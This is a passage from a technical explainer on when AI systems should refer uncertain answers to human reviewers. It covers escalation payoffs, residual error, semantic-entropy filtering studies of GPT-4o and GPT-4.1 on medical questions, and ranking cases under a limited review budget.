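The system was right on 92.3 per cent of the scans it kept, but 53 of its 89 referrals were needless, and it failed to refer 25 of its 61 errors. With the payoffs from the birthplace example, a needless escalation loses 0.8 and a missed error loses 2.2, so catching one more error is worth nearly three needless escalations. When answers are nested, escalating a question when "France" would have satisfied the user is a milder mistake that loses only 0.4.

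Missed errors may need to be counted separately by type. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, passing the most uncertain 75 per cent of digestive-tract images to a person raised accuracy on the rest from 68.3 to 85.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the system still missed 39 per cent of the abnormal images it kept.

It also helps to divide the number of errors by all cases instead of only those the system keeps. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a paper on reviewing cancer-treatment records, defines residual error as the number of unreviewed patients with a mistake divided by all patients. Review burden is the share of patients that clinicians must review before residual error falls to 5 per cent and stays there. A system can't lower its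 residual error just by discarding easy cases, but its accuracy on the cases it keeps can rise or fall with the mix of cases.

### Two medical tests of semantic entropy

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the counting form of semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer each question 15 times, and the same model then grouped its answers by two-way entailment. They rejected questions whose entropy was above a cut-off and measured the accuracy of a separate low-temperature answer to each remaining question. The counts below are derived from their results on the two datasets.

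| Model and cut-off | Kept, right | Kept, wrong | Rejected, right | Rejected, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 329 | 170 | 36 | 171 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 255 | 79 | 110 | 262 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 378 | 248 | 9 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 341 | 158 | 46 | 161 |

At the stricter cut-off, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7 to 76.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 54.8 to 68.3 per cent. (Wienholt and colleagues print 63.8 for GPT-4.1, but their results for the separate datasets and their stated gain of 13.5 points both imply 68.3.) The filter caught 77 per cent of GPT-4o's errors but only 50 per cent of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1 varied its answers less. With the payoffs from the birthplace example, GPT-4o would average 0.24 per question at the stricter cut-off, only slightly more than the 0.20 from sending every question to a person. GPT-4.1 would average 0.09. Wienholt and colleagues therefore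 advise using held-out data to set the cut-off separately for each model and use.

Both cut-offs are more lenient than they look, because this study uses base-10 logarithms. Fifteen answers that split nine to six between two contradictory diagnoses score 0.29 and pass the stricter cut-off. Nine answers of "pneumonia" and six of "pneumonia in the right lung" get the same score. The birthplace sample would score 0.56, so only the stricter cut-off would reject it.

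The results also varied with the type of question. When asked what was abnormal in an image, GPT-4.1 was right 12.8 per cent of the time, and only 9.7 per cent on the 31 such questions that passed the stricter cut-off. For these questions, consistent answers were no more likely to be correct. Sampling and comparing the answers cost about 72 cents per question with GPT-4o, mostly for the entailment checks.

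In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o more than 1,600 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology and collected ten answers to each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity. On 105 questions that three specialists checked, its AUROC was 0.97, although the specialists found the clustering fully correct for only 30 per cent of questions.

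The figure of 0.97 is probably too favourable. When all ten answers formed one cluster, the specialists rated the cluster's meaning right in 90 per cent of cases but the answer with the lowest perplexity right in only 57 per cent, so the labels depended heavily on what the specialists were asked to judge. The automatic marking required two-way entailment with the reference, so it would again count true but vaguer answers as wrong.

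Both studies used existing questions, and no one reviewed the rejected cases as part of real care. The results show which cases a filter would pass to doctors, but not whether the doctors would then correct the errors or how the extra work would affect them.

### When people can review only a few cases

A fixed threshold can send reviewers more cases than they have time for. *AdaSwitch3D*, a system that outlines breast tumours in MRI scans, sets its threshold to refer 20 per cent of the validation cases and keeps that threshold for the final test. This limits the workload but doesn't ensure that the referred cases contain the errors.

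When only a fixed number of answers can be reviewed, the most doubtful ones may not be the most worth checking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers for review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. One ranked answers by the risk of error. The other also considered how serious the error was and how easily it could be corrected from the evidence. Almost all the answers selected by each method were wrong, but a fixed rule could repair about 43 of the errors in the first selection and about 102 in the second. The errors were artificial and no people took part, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to repair.

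When answers are nested, a suitable way to rank questions for review is by how much a review would add to the best reply the system could give on its own. For the user who needs the composer's city, the reply "France" is worth −0.05 and a review is worth 0.20, so the review adds 0.25. The user who can use the country would lose 0.34 from a review. Ranking by semantic entropy would give the two users' questions equal priority.
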